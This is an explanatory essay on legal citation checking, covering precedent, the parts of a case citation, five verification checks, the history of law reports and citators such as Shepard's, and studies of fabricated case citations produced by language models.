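# Legal citation checking and what it offers AI systems that cite sources

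## What a legal citation promises and how it can fail

Legal citation checking means confirming that a court decision cited in an argument exists, supports the point it is cited for, and still counts as law. Lawyers do it routinely in common-law countries such as England, the United States, Canada and Australia, where judges decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions. A lawyer who tells a court what the law is will usually cite an earlier decision, using a short coded reference that lets the judge and the other side look it up.

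Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the old chore of checking citations urgent, because they can write references that look right but point to sources that don't exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted more than 1,000 court filings that contained invented citations. Chatbots now also attach sources to answers about news, medicine and science, and readers of those answers face much the same questions as a judge reading a brief, the written argument a party files with a court.

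### Precedent and holding

Common-law courts must often follow earlier decisions even when they think the earlier judges got the law wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a precedent is a decision on a disputed question of law that later courts treat as part of the law itself. They must follow it until a court with the power to overrule it does so. Lawyers call this doctrine stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided.

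Whether a precedent binds a court depends on which court decided it. *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* (Murrill, 2018) distinguishes vertical precedent, which requires a lower court to follow the courts above it in the same jurisdiction, from horizontal precedent, under which a court follows its own past decisions unless it finds exceptional reasons not to. Decisions from other courts are only persuasive, meaning a judge may adopt their reasoning but doesn't have to. For example, a federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, but need not follow the federal appeals court in Chicago.

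Only the holding of a binding decision, the point of law that the case decided, binds later courts. Judges also make remarks in passing, called obiter dicta, which later courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow. The two can be hard to tell apart because judges rarely spell out their own holding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable, although she had no contract with it. The holding could be a rule about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A lawyer has to read the whole judgment to decide which, and sometimes the judgment leaves the question open.

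Later courts can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new facts differ in a way that matters. Suppose a court has ruled that anyone who receives trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must give it back. A later court faces a recipient who has already used the gift as security for a loan. It may let that recipient keep the property, which narrows the earlier ruling without overturning it. Courts can also apply a precedent broadly. The legal scholar Randy Kozel observes that US Supreme Court justices commonly defer to their predecessors' broad reasoning, well beyond the strict holdings.

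### The parts of a citation

In 1993 the Second Circuit ordered a new trial in an asbestos case, because the trial court had heard the claims of 48 plaintiffs together. A lawyer who relied on the fifth page of that opinion would cite it like this:

*Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, 995 F.2d 346, 350 (2d Cir. 1993)

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, sets out the usual pattern for US cases, and this one follows it.

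| Part | In this citation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co. | The parties after whom lawyers name the case |
| Volume | 995 | The volume in which the opinion appears |
| Reporter | F.2d | The published series of decisions, here the *Federal Reporter*, second series |
| First page | 346 | The page on which the opinion begins |
| Pinpoint | 350 | The exact page on which the writer relies |
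| Court | 2d Cir. | The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit |
| Year | 1993 | The year of the decision |

According to *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* (Martin, 2013), a legal citation should identify a document and the relevant part of it, let readers find that part in whatever library or database they have, and help them decide whether to look it up. Much of that help comes from the court and year, which show a judge at a glance how old the decision is and whether it could be binding.

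The writer also makes a claim by where they place a citation. According to Romig's *The Indigo Book* (2022), a free manual of US citation, a citation that follows a sentence supports the claim in that sentence. Short signals can change this. For example, "but see" introduces authority that contradicts the claim. Verma used an AI classifier to sort the citations in two collections of US opinions and briefs, and found that about 70% directly supported a legal rule. The rest traced a case's history through the courts or supplied background and comparison.

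### The five checks

Anyone who means to rely on a citation has five questions to answer.

1. Existence: is there a decision at this reference?
2. Identity: is it the decision that the writer named?
3. Wording: do the quoted words appear at the cited place?
4. Support: does the decision support the proposition?
5. Standing: is it still good law on that point, or has a later court or a legislature displaced it?

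A fabricated citation, whose source does not exist, fails at the first or second check. A misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something it does not contain, and it fails at the fourth. Failures at the third check can look especially convincing. Verma reproduces one from a real court filing. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* exists, and the volume and page are correct, but the opinion does not contain the passage about a "nondelegable" duty that the filer put in quotation marks.

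### One citation through all five

Liu and colleagues asked a series of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents and then checked every case the models cited. One of the citations was this:

*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)

Every part of the citation is in its proper place. Volume 995 and page 348 both exist, so the citation passes a loose existence check. It fails a strict one because no opinion begins on page 348, which is the third page of *Malcolm*, an opinion that runs from 346 to 354. A database that indexed only first pages would return nothing, while one that accepted any page would return *Malcolm*.

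The citation fails the identity check because pages 352–53 concern whether a jury could keep dozens of asbestos claims apart, and have nothing to do with grand juries. Checking only the court and year would not have revealed the error, since *Malcolm* is a Second Circuit decision from 1993 too. A decision can have more than one name. The appeal in *Malcolm* was between Keene Corporation and Roberta Kranz, and a trial judge, Sweet (1993), noted in *In re New York Asbestos Litigation* that the decision is also called *Kranz v. National Gypsum Co.* A program that compared names letter by letter would reject a sound citation under that second name.

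A real check would stop there. To show the other three, suppose the drafter corrects the reference to *Malcolm* and uses it in a brief against a joint trial of asbestos claims. The brief is invented, but the passages from *Malcolm* are real.

The brief quotes *Malcolm*, at page 352, for the sentence "The benefits of efficiency can never be purchased at the cost of fairness." Judge McLaughlin wrote that sentence in his opinion, but it is on page 350, so the wording check fails at the cited page and the drafter has to correct the pinpoint. Page 350 also includes a passage about "a paramount concern for a fair and impartial trial", which McLaughlin was quoting from an earlier decision, *Johnson v. Celotex Corp.* If a brief presented those words as *Malcolm*'s own, a text search would find them, but the attribution would be wrong.

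The drafter cites *Malcolm* for the claim that federal courts may not try asbestos cases together. The case does not support that claim, although the corrected quotation seems to fit it. On page 354, McLaughlin declined to condemn all such joint trials and called the holding "narrow". The trial involved 48 plaintiffs, 25 direct defendants and evidence about more than 250 worksites, and the court concluded that so much material had probably confused the jury. *Malcolm* therefore supports an objection to a joint trial on that scale.

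A claim somewhere in between is harder to judge, and two careful lawyers could disagree about whether the citation is sound. If the brief cited *Malcolm* against a joint trial of twelve workers from twelve different sites, its lawyer could point out that McLaughlin treated the lack of a common worksite as the crucial difference from an earlier joint trial that the court had viewed favourably. Opposing counsel could answer that McLaughlin also stressed the number of plaintiffs, and contrasted the 48 plaintiffs with a trial that had only twelve.

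*Malcolm*'s standing depends on how courts have treated it since 1993. New York's state courts do not have to follow a federal appeals court on such a question, but they have found *Malcolm* persuasive. In 2014 a state appeals court acknowledged the factors listed in *Malcolm* as guidelines for deciding when to join cases, according to a later decision published by the New York Courts. *Malcolm* also appears in the New York Appellate Digest as the "seminal case" on joining asbestos claims. These favourable mentions are reassuring, but they do not rule out an unfavourable one elsewhere. A lawyer needs a citator to check for that, which is an index that lists the later decisions citing each case.

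*Quill Corp. v. North Dakota*, 504 U.S. 298 (1992), shows how a citation can fail the fifth check. In that case, the Supreme Court barred states from making a retailer collect sales tax unless it had a physical presence in the state. The Court overruled *Quill* in 2018 in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, as Murrill recounts. A brief that cited *Quill* for the old rule as present law could pass the first four checks and still mislead the court. Yet Romig properly cites *Quill* in *The Indigo Book* for a sentence about what the law required before 2018. Checking whether a case still stands therefore requires looking at the particular claim it is cited to support.

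### What a lookup can settle

Software can do the first two checks by looking up the volume, reporter and page, then comparing the name of the case it finds with the name in the citation. Verma concludes that database lookups largely catch invented cases. But databases can miss genuine citations. Liu and colleagues found 132 in their test material that returned no result from CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. An empty result therefore doesn't prove that a case was invented, but it is a reason to look elsewhere. Software can check the wording nearly as mechanically if it has the full text with the original page numbers, which free copies sometimes lack.

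Support and standing need judgement. To decide whether *Malcolm* supports a sentence, someone must work out what it held and how far that holding reaches. Checking standing can be nearly as simple as a lookup when a later court has explicitly overruled the case, but later courts are often less direct. *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993) quotes an 1819 letter in which the Supreme Court justice Joseph Story warned that a holding might be merely "shaken", or come under attack on a single point. Even with a list of later cases, a lawyer still has to decide whether the holding stands.

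### How a language model produces a reference

A language model is trained on a vast body of text to predict the next fragment, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Legal citations are easy to imitate this way because they follow a regular pattern: a name, a number, one of a fairly small set of reporter abbreviations, and another number. If a famous citation appeared many times in the training text, the model will usually predict the correct digits. For an obscure case, it still produces digits in the same format, but they may be wrong. Many real cases are named *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, so the model is likely to produce that name whether or not such a case appears at the cited page. Unless the developer has connected the model to a search tool, it does not check the citation against a list of decisions.

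To measure how often this goes wrong, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT. They checked the resulting 8,000 or more case citations against CourtListener and Westlaw, a commercial legal database. About a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are more useful for seeing how the rate changed than for judging current systems. They are also a lower bound on error, because the study checked only whether each cited case existed and matched its citation.

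The more citations a document has, the more likely it is that at least one is fabricated. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fabricated, a brief with 15 of them would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one fabrication (1 − 0.9343¹⁵). At 1.23% per citation, the chance would be about 17%. Real errors probably cluster, which would change these figures. The newer models in the experiment also put more citations into each document than the older ones did.

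The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of documents, such as a database of court opinions, and gives the model the passages it finds to use in writing its answer. Developers often combine this with attribution, which links each statement in the answer to a source that supports it. If the software takes its references directly from the database records, the cited cases will usually exist and be correctly identified. The other checks are still needed, because the search can return an overruled case and the model can misread a valid one. A system could retrieve *Malcolm*, quote page 350 word for word, and attach the quotation to the claim that federal courts may not try asbestos cases together. A reader who followed the link would find the quoted sentence, but would have to read on to page 354 to discover that the claim was wrong.

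## How law reports made decisions findable and their text trustworthy

Anyone can look up *Malcolm* at 995 F.2d 346 because a publisher printed the opinion, numbered its pages and sold identical volumes to libraries across the United States. Lawyers in medieval England could not look up most decisions, and when written accounts did appear, they often conflicted with one another.

### From memory to print

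Medieval court clerks recorded English cases on plea rolls, but according to Ogden they left out the facts and the judges' reasons. The few lawyers and judges who cited earlier decisions relied on memory or on notes of cases they had watched. Around 1250 Henry de Bracton collected about 2,000 cases from the rolls and used them to write a treatise on English law. About fifty manuscript copies survive, and they differ a great deal because copyists made mistakes and sometimes changed the text on purpose.

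Regular reporting began with the Year Books, which ran from 1285 to 1537. Apprentices to the law wrote these case notes in Anglo-Norman, according to the *History* by the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR), the charity that publishes England's main law reports. Leaf numbers varied between handwritten copies, so lawyers cited a case by the year of the king's reign and the court term. To find it, a reader had to search every case from that term.

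William Caxton introduced printing to England in 1476. Every copy of a printed edition had the same pages, so a lawyer could direct a judge to an exact place. By the sixteenth century, reporters were publishing volumes under their own names. Edward Coke, who began publishing his reports in 1600, doubled the number of volumes available in England. Ogden quotes the historian Percy Winfield, who observed that vague phrases such as "I have seen" and "I remember" tended to disappear from legal argument as printed reports spread.

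### Rival accounts of one case

A printed report was easy to find but could be wrong. English judges usually gave their decisions aloud, so lawyers depended on what a reporter in the courtroom wrote down. In the eighteenth century, several reporters often attended the same case and published competing accounts. ICLR (2015), in an essay for its 150th anniversary, notes that some cases appear in different series with different holdings. Two lawyers could therefore cite the same case for different rules, each with a printed report to support them.

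Some judges refused to let lawyers cite the worst reporters. Lord Mansfield banned them from citing Barnardiston's reports of Chancery cases from 1726 to 1735. Lord Kenyon called one report in the eighth volume of the *Modern Reports* "totally mistaken", and said the same of nine out of ten cases in that book. People said that Espinasse, whose reports cover 1793 to 1807, was deaf and "heard one half of a case and reported the other."

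Judges also corrected reports from memory. The jurist Frederick Pollock, whom Ogden quotes, wrote that a more accurate report or the clear recollection of the court or the lawyers could always contradict a printed report. This gave judges some protection against careless reporters. But before 1865, according to The Open University's *The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting*, a court that did not want to follow a decision could also cast doubt on the accuracy of the report.

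ICLR replaced these reporters, so it has some interest in repeating the insults, but it also acknowledges that lawyers still cite many of the old reports. Their quality varied so much that a lawyer needed to know the reporter's reputation as well as the page number. Nineteenth-century scholars wrote books about which reporters to trust.

### The Incorporated Council of Law Reporting

In 1863 the barrister W. T. S. Daniel complained to the Solicitor-General, one of the government's senior lawyers, that England had sixteen authorised series of law reports. He objected to their cost, their delays and the way they chose cases. Reporters included decisions that were useless as precedents because their rivals had included them, and leaving one out might hurt sales. According to ICLR, the sixteen series and six more general ones together cost about £45, without binding or an index.

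Barristers agreed on a replacement at a meeting on 28 November 1864. A council of barristers and solicitors would supervise the reports without pay and publish them at a moderate price. The council, ICLR, began work in 1865 and charged subscribers five guineas (£5.25) a year.

Nathaniel Lindley, a barrister who later became one of the country's most senior judges, had written a paper on which cases reporters should include. He wanted them to report every case that introduced a new principle, materially changed an existing one, settled a doubtful question or was "peculiarly instructive" for some other reason. He thought they should leave out cases that passed without discussion, had no value as precedents or largely repeated earlier reports. ICLR still uses these criteria. Its reporters and editors decide what to publish, although a judge or lawyer sometimes suggests a case.

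Lindley also said that a good report should give the parties, the nature of the formal claims and defences, the essential facts, counsel's arguments, the grounds for the judgment and the court's order. This standard form helps a reader separate the holding from remarks made in passing. The reporter adds a short summary at the top, called a headnote. ICLR's editors also check the citations and quotations in the judgment itself. Judges misquote cases too, and this check can catch their errors before other lawyers copy them.

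Joshua Williams, a member of the committee that planned ICLR, proposed instead that courts put all their judgments in writing and give every lawyer quick and cheap access to them. The profession did not adopt the idea, which would have made citations easier to check. ICLR's selective reports gave lawyers a better text of the important cases, but lawyers could not use them to show that a case was invented, because a missing decision might be a real one that no reporter had thought worth printing.

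### Which version a court accepts

English courts now tell lawyers which report to use. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Practice Direction* (2012), a set of instructions from the Lord Chief Justice, a lawyer must cite the highest available version on this list:

1. The official *Law Reports*, which ICLR publishes.
2. The *Weekly Law Reports*, also from ICLR, or the *All England Law Reports*.
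3. An authoritative specialist series with headnotes, written by legally qualified reporters.
4. Any other published report.
5. The official transcript, if nobody has reported the case.

The *Law Reports* come first in the order of citation because they are the most authoritative and include a summary of the lawyers' arguments. A lawyer may depart from this order if another report is fuller or if two reports conflict, but must explain why and give the alternative references. The court can then see both texts and the reason for choosing between them, whereas an eighteenth-century judge might have relied on memory to settle such a conflict.

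The same instructions address errors introduced after a judge has spoken. Lawyers must not use the text handed out in court when an official transcript exists, because the judge may have revised the text since. Anyone who presents an electronic copy of a report must be satisfied that it is not garbled. If there is doubt, the court relies on the printed version, unless the report's editor has certified that the electronic version corrects a mistake in the printed one.

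Lawyers should not usually cite an unreported case unless it contains a legal principle that they cannot find in a reported one. This rule keeps courts from receiving too many transcripts, but it also means a genuine decision can be a poor authority to cite.

### Numbers that courts assign

By the late 1990s electronic databases had made many unreported judgments available, and these had no volume or page number. From January 2001 the English Court of Appeal and part of the High Court began to number their own judgments. Inner Temple Library's *Neutral Citations* reproduces the rules, which use this example:

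*Smith v Jones* [2001] EWCA Civ 10 at [30]

The letters stand for the England and Wales Court of Appeal, Civil Division. The judgment is the tenth that the division numbered in 2001, and the lawyer relies on paragraph 30. The court also assigns the paragraph numbers, and every later version of the judgment must keep them. Readers with a free web copy or a bound volume can therefore find the same passage, even if their pages break in different places.

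A neutral citation identifies a judgment but not where a report of it is published. Once a report appears, lawyers put the neutral citation before the report's volume and page numbers. They still follow the order of preference above when choosing which version of the text to use, so the English system now relies on court numbers to identify a decision and on professional editors to supply the best version of it.

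The British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII), a free database, assigned unofficial numbers to cases from before the courts' own numbering system began. BAILII warns that judgments from different divisions of the High Court can share one of these numbers, so a citation also needs the name of the division. Software that ignored the division, given in the last few letters of the citation, could open the wrong case.

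### Who owned the page numbers in the United States

American reporting began much as it had in England, with lawyers who took notes in court and published them. Ephraim Kirby published a volume of Connecticut cases in 1789 because, he wrote, earlier decisions were "soon forgot, or misunderstood, or erroneously reported from memory". Ogden explains that during the nineteenth century states appointed official reporters and required their courts to issue written opinions. This largely removed the problem of rival texts, because judges now wrote the opinions themselves.

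The numbers still came from publishers. Courts have denied copyright in the text of opinions since the Supreme Court decided *Wheaton v. Peters* in 1834, as Mostly IP History's *Video Post* (2018) notes. Anyone could reprint an opinion, but lawyers needed to know where it appeared in the books everyone else used. For most of the country, the West Publishing Company published those books. A U.S. Department of Justice brief described West as the only publisher to issue the decisions of the federal appeals and trial courts in comprehensive book form.

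West called its collection the National Reporter System. It includes the *Federal Reporter*, so both the 346 and the 350 in the citation to *Malcolm* are West's page numbers. In *West Pub. Co. v. Mead Data Cent., Inc* (1986), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit described how West prepared a case for publication. Its staff checked the citations in the opinion, wrote a synopsis and headnotes, chose a series and volume, and arranged the cases within that volume. West then numbered the pages in sequence. Some courts later required citations to West's version, so anyone arguing a case there had to use a private company's page numbers.

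Mead Data Central's legal database, LEXIS, competed with West. LEXIS had always given the West page number where each case began, which West accepted as fair use. In June 1985 Mead announced that it would also mark where each later West page began within the text. This feature, known as star pagination, would let lawyers cite the exact page of a passage without opening West's books. West sued, and the Eighth Circuit upheld an order temporarily blocking the feature. The judges reasoned that West's arrangement of cases was original enough for copyright, and that the page numbers expressed that arrangement. Mead and West announced a settlement in July 1988, according to Donham's *Copyright, Compilations, and Public Policy*.

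The Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist*, a case about a telephone directory, weakened West's position. The Court held that copyright in a collection of facts covers only original choices in selecting and arranging them, however much work the collection took. Two publishers that put court opinions on CD-ROM then asked the courts to declare that they could use West's page numbers.

They won in 1998, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found in *Matthew Bender & Company, Inc. v. West Publishing Co* (1998) that West's page numbers involved no creativity, because a computer program placed the page breaks. West also argued that the disc copied its arrangement of cases, since a user with all the page numbers could put the cases back into West's order. The majority answered that users could already do this with the first-page references, which West allowed. They also held that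 a disc does not copy an arrangement if the user has to rebuild it.

One judge dissented, and the decision did not overrule the Eighth Circuit, a court of equal rank. But the Second Circuit was able to draw on *Feist*, which came after the Eighth Circuit's decision.

Even when page numbers may be copied, someone has to add them to a free database. HyperLaw, one of the two CD-ROM publishers, obtained its opinions directly from the courts and still had to add West's page breaks. Free collections face the same task today. Liu and colleagues note that public databases sometimes lack official page numbers because the numbers originate in commercial formatting, and that their absence makes pinpoint citations harder for people and software to check. Paid access is a poor alternative for people without a lawyer, since the federal courts' own records system charges by the page and commercial services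 can charge up to $100 for a search.

### CanLII and the simple search

Canada has come closer to what Joshua Williams wanted. The Federation of Law Societies of Canada, the umbrella group for the bodies that regulate lawyers, maintains a free database called CanLII. It covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a 2025 decision in which the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American court could not fairly expect someone without a subscription to a commercial database to check so easily.

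Judges use CanLII in the same way. In *Ko v. Li*, a 2025 Ontario case, the judge clicked on links in a lawyer's written argument, but they did not lead to the cases cited. He searched CanLII and found nothing. The lawyer later admitted that she had used ChatGPT and had not verified the citations, according to extracts in the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026).

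The search is harder for older or very new cases. In *Does This Case Really Exist?*, Tredwell writes as a librarian whom lawyers often ask to find missing cases. Most turn out to have a misspelled name or a wrong number. Some older decisions are in no online database or printed series, and a court may not yet have released a recent one. Tredwell therefore looks for other decisions, books or articles that mention the case, then asks the lawyer where the citation came from. If it came from a general-purpose chatbot and no other source mentions the case, Tredwell concludes that the case is invented.

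Dates can help too. Canadian courts began to use neutral citations in the late 1990s, so Tredwell treats one with an earlier date as a warning sign. A reader replied that Alberta's appeal court has neutral citations for some older cases, such as *R. v. Piche*, 1979 ABCA 92. A program that rejected every early neutral citation would reject some real decisions.

Even a conclusive search doesn't help if the person who learns the result ignores it. In August 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife $1,000 after he cited four cases that did not exist. Before he filed his arguments, a lawyer had told him the cases were not real, but he left them in, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000...* (2026).

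### What an existence check presupposes

Failing to find a case in a database proves that it is invented only if the database holds every decision the citation could refer to. Lawyers cite from a closed set, since only courts can issue decisions, but it is difficult to collect the whole set in one place. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not find 2,854 of them on CourtListener. Almost all of these were presumably genuine, so a program that treated every missing case as fake would have wrongly flagged about one citation in ten.

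If a court numbers its judgments 1, 2, 3 and so on each year, anyone running a database can see which ones it lacks, and a citation with a number higher than the last one of the year must be wrong. Page numbers in a printed series don't show which decisions the publisher left out.

Each decision also needs an identifier that stays the same wherever the text appears, like those many scientific papers have. Most of the citations missing from CourtListener used numbers from Westlaw or LEXIS. These numbers may be stable, but readers without a subscription may be unable to look them up.

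Finally, people need to be able to open the text of a decision, because a false quotation can be attributed to a real case with a correct citation. In *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), before the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, a lawyer cited real decisions with correct neutral citations, but seven paragraphs of the written argument contained quotations that did not appear in those decisions. The lawyer denied using AI and blamed carelessness. The judge, who had also heard *Ko v. Li*, found this explanation hard to understand but made no finding about AI. He suggested, hypothetically, that a lawyer might have checked that each case was real without reading it.

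Public access also allows outsiders to check the courts. *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* (Mach, 2026) reports on one such audit in Canada. After the audit, the Federal Court's chief justice said the court would review the flagged cases.

The citations in *Kapahi* had no paragraph numbers, so readers could not tell where in each case to look for the quotations. Earlier, in *R. v. Chand*, a 2025 Ontario criminal case, one of the defence lawyer's citations seemed to be fictitious, and others led to unrelated cases or to real ones that did not support the point. The judge told the lawyer to rewrite the submissions with a link to each case on CanLII or a similar site and the number of the paragraph that supported each point.

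## Shepard's Citations and the record of what later courts did

The text of a decision does not show whether it is still good law. The opinion in *Malcolm*, at 995 F.2d 346, reads the same today as it did in 1993, whatever other courts have done to it since. To find out, a lawyer needs a citator, a tool that American lawyers and publishers developed during the nineteenth century. One citator, Shepard's Citations, became so common that lawyers call the check "Shepardizing".

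### Lists of overruled cases

Simon Greenleaf was the only lawyer in Gray, Maine, when he based an argument on an English decision that seemed to settle the question. The court told him that the decision had no authority because a later court had overruled it. According to Ogden, Greenleaf then tried to find out which other reported cases were no longer authoritative. Justice Joseph Story, who heard federal cases in Maine, sent him his own list of such cases.

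Greenleaf published *A Collection of Cases Overruled, Doubted, or Limited in Their Application* in 1821. The first edition listed about 600 overruled cases, and the third, in 1840, listed about 3,000. Many entries included the later judge's words. Gallagher Law Library (2011) quotes one judge who called a case "very unintelligible and illy reported". Greenleaf had blank pages bound into the book so that owners could add new cases. A reviewer complained that he did not always identify which point in a case the later court had rejected.

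American lawyers needed such a list more than English ones did. Each state had its own courts, which could treat the same decision differently, and American judges were more willing to overrule earlier decisions. The US Supreme Court first overruled one of its own decisions in 1810, while the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, did not expressly claim that power until 1966. One commentator estimated in 1871 that courts had overruled or doubted about 6,000 American and English cases.

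A careful lawyer could keep track by "noting up", which meant reading each new volume of reports and writing its decisions in the margins beside the older cases they affected. By 1895, doing this for the whole United States would have meant reading 200 pages a day, 300 days a year.

### Following a case forward

Greenleaf recorded only the cases whose authority later courts had weakened. In 1857 Samuel Linn published an index that listed, for every Pennsylvania Supreme Court case, the court's later decisions that cited it. Linn saw that a reader can easily trace a legal rule backwards by looking up the cases an opinion cites, but can't trace it forwards the same way because, as he put it, "no case can refer to future cases which then have no existence."

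His solution was to list, under each case, the later opinions that cited it. If a new opinion cites ten older cases, the compiler adds the new opinion's volume and page to the entries for all ten. A lawyer who looks up any of the ten then finds the new opinion, and can follow a rule from its first appearance to its latest. Indexes of scientific papers later used the same idea.

Linn also used asterisks to distinguish citations made by the court from those in the lawyers' arguments, which carry no authority. In a second part of the book, he listed the cases that later decisions had affected and quoted what the court said about each. He called a case overruled only if the court had used that word. He knew courts often overrule a case in effect without saying so, but he thought a compiler who guessed at this would mislead more readers than he helped.

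### Shepard's gummed slips

Frank Shepard sold law books in Chicago. According to LexisNexis, the legal database company that now owns his citator, he noticed that the lawyers he visited were all writing notes about later cases in the margins of their books. He began selling them the notes ready-made, starting with Illinois. LexisNexis dates his first publication to 1873, but Ogden found evidence for 1875, including a notice about Shepard's new shop in a Chicago legal newspaper that September.

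Shepard printed the notes on gummed paper. The buyer cut out each one and stuck it beside the case in the bound volume, which "any office boy" could do, according to the instructions. On an 1887 sheet for Massachusetts, "129 60" appears under the heading "1 1", which means that a decision at volume 129, page 60, cites the case that begins on page 1 of volume 1. Shepard didn't give the later case's name, its subject or how it treated the earlier case, so the lawyer had to look up every later decision to learn whether it mattered.

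### How to read an entry

Shepard's competitors gave more information about each citation. Robert Desty's *Federal Citations* of 1878 covered 27,000 cases. For each later citation, Desty described the point of law in a phrase and used one of thirteen letter codes to show how the later court had treated the case. In the 1890s two Texas lawyers, A. C. King and H. B. Leonard, fit similar information into columns almost as compact as Shepard's.

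Their 1894 book for California has this line in the section for volume 1 of the *California Reports*, under the number 441:

c 2 ¹66

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 441 | The page of volume 1 on which the older case begins |
| c | The treatment, probably "criticised", as in later Shepard's volumes |
| 2 | The volume that contains the later case, also in the *California Reports* |
| ¹ | The point cited, here the first in the numbered summary above the older opinion |
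| 66 | The page of the later case |

Another line under the same number, "37 ⁴675", refers to a decision at volume 37, page 675, that cites the fourth point of the older case. This line has no treatment letter. A lawyer who relied on the first point would want to read the decision in volume 2 before anything else, while one who relied on the fourth could start with the decision in volume 37.

Shepard died in 1900, and his company soon adopted both features. Reviewers in 1903 described small figures that marked the point cited and letters that marked nine treatments: affirmed, criticised, distinguished, explained, followed, harmonized, limited, modified and overruled.

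### Why the plainest index won

For about 25 years, Shepard's was the most successful citator even though it was one of the least informative. Ogden attributes its success to Shepard's plan to cover every state uniformly and keep the lists current. Most other compilers published one book and did not continue it. Desty did not promise to update his. In 1882 Stewart Rapalje and Robert Lawrence announced an annual series but published only one volume. Klemp-Skirvin's *Shepardizing citation research* also credits Shepard's update subscriptions with putting him ahead of his competitors.

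Being out of date is a serious weakness in this kind of book, because a single new decision can make an entry wrong. If a court overruled a case in 1879, Desty's careful description of how courts had treated it up to 1878 would falsely reassure the reader. A new Shepard's supplement would give only a number, but that number would lead the reader to the overruling decision.

Shepard's lists were also cheaper to produce. A clerk could copy citations out of new opinions, but reading the opinions to decide how they treated each case required legal training, which Shepard did not have.

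King and Leonard sold supplements too, so updating can't be the whole explanation. They also had the backing of West, which began selling their citators in 1895 for $7.50 a volume. Ogden found no new volumes in the series after that year. She guesses that it had too few subscribers or that the editorial work cost too much. Shepard's had already built a national business when it added treatment letters, so it may have been better able to afford the extra work.

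By the middle of the twentieth century, lawyers took the check for granted. Jerry Giesler, later a celebrated defence lawyer, lost one of his first cases because he relied on a decision that had since been reversed. The judge told him in chambers, "Always Shepardize your case," and Giesler had to find out what "Shepardize" meant.

### From printed columns to coloured signals

The first online citator, Auto-Cite, started as an internal tool that the publisher Lawyers Co-op built in the late 1960s so that its editors could verify cases. By 1975 LEXIS was offering it to subscribers in some regions. Auto-Cite gave a case's alternative citations and a limited history of the case, but did not show how other cases had treated it. Westlaw made Shepard's available online in 1980, and LEXIS had it by 1983.

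Lawyers no longer had to search through several printed volumes and supplements, but the information was no newer than in the books. New opinions appeared online within days or even hours, but Shepard's editors matched each citation to a numbered headnote and had to wait about three months for West to write the headnotes. In 1989 Westlaw and Shepard's introduced a preview service that took citations straight from West's early copies of new opinions.

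Westlaw introduced its citator, KeyCite, in 1997 as an alternative to Shepard's, according to Emory University's *Case Law and Citators*. Shepard's is now available only from LexisNexis. Both services put a coloured symbol beside a case to show the most serious thing that has happened to it, and list the decisions that cite it, each with a short label for how it treated the case.

LexisNexis describes a process in which software finds the citations and legal terms in a new opinion. Editors with legal training then read the opinion and decide what it did to each earlier case. They choose from a fixed list of labels, which LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and Analysis Phrases* defines. These are some of the most common:

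| Colour | Label | What the later court did |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Overruled by | Expressly overruled or disapproved all or part of the case |
| Red | Abrogated by | Overruled or departed from it in effect, but not explicitly |
| Orange | Questioned by | Questioned whether it is still valid because of a later event, such as another court's overruling |
| Yellow | Criticized by | Disagreed with it, perhaps without the power to change its authority |
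| Yellow | Distinguished by | Found that the facts differed or that the law applied differently |
| Green | Followed by | Relied on it as binding or persuasive |
| Blue | Explained by | Interpreted or clarified it |

The colours are a rough guide. Suppose a judge accepted everything in *Malcolm* but allowed a joint trial because only three workers were involved. An editor could label that decision "distinguished by", which carries a yellow signal. The same signal covers "criticized by", which might describe a judge who thought the Second Circuit had got the law wrong.

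KeyCite's labels are less uniform. Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, examined 227 cases with a yellow KeyCite flag and counted 57 different explanatory phrases, such as "declined to extend by" and "called into doubt by". KeyCite takes these phrases from the opinions, and Kirschenfeld found no published definitions of them. A fixed list is easier to learn, but an editor must sometimes force an ambiguous remark into the nearest category.

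In the Canadian version of KeyCite, a yellow flag may mean only that editors have not yet analysed a new treatment of the case, according to *KeyCite flags and icons for cases* from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

### The same dispute and other disputes

A decision can lose its authority when a higher court reverses it on appeal or when a court in an unrelated dispute overrules it years later. Citators list reversals under direct history, which covers what happened in the same dispute, and overrulings under later treatment, which covers what other courts said about the decision.

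*Malcolm* is part of the direct history of the trial court's judgment in that asbestos case, because the Second Circuit ordered a new trial. The 2014 New York decision that acknowledged *Malcolm*'s factors as guidelines arose from another lawsuit, so it is later treatment of *Malcolm*.

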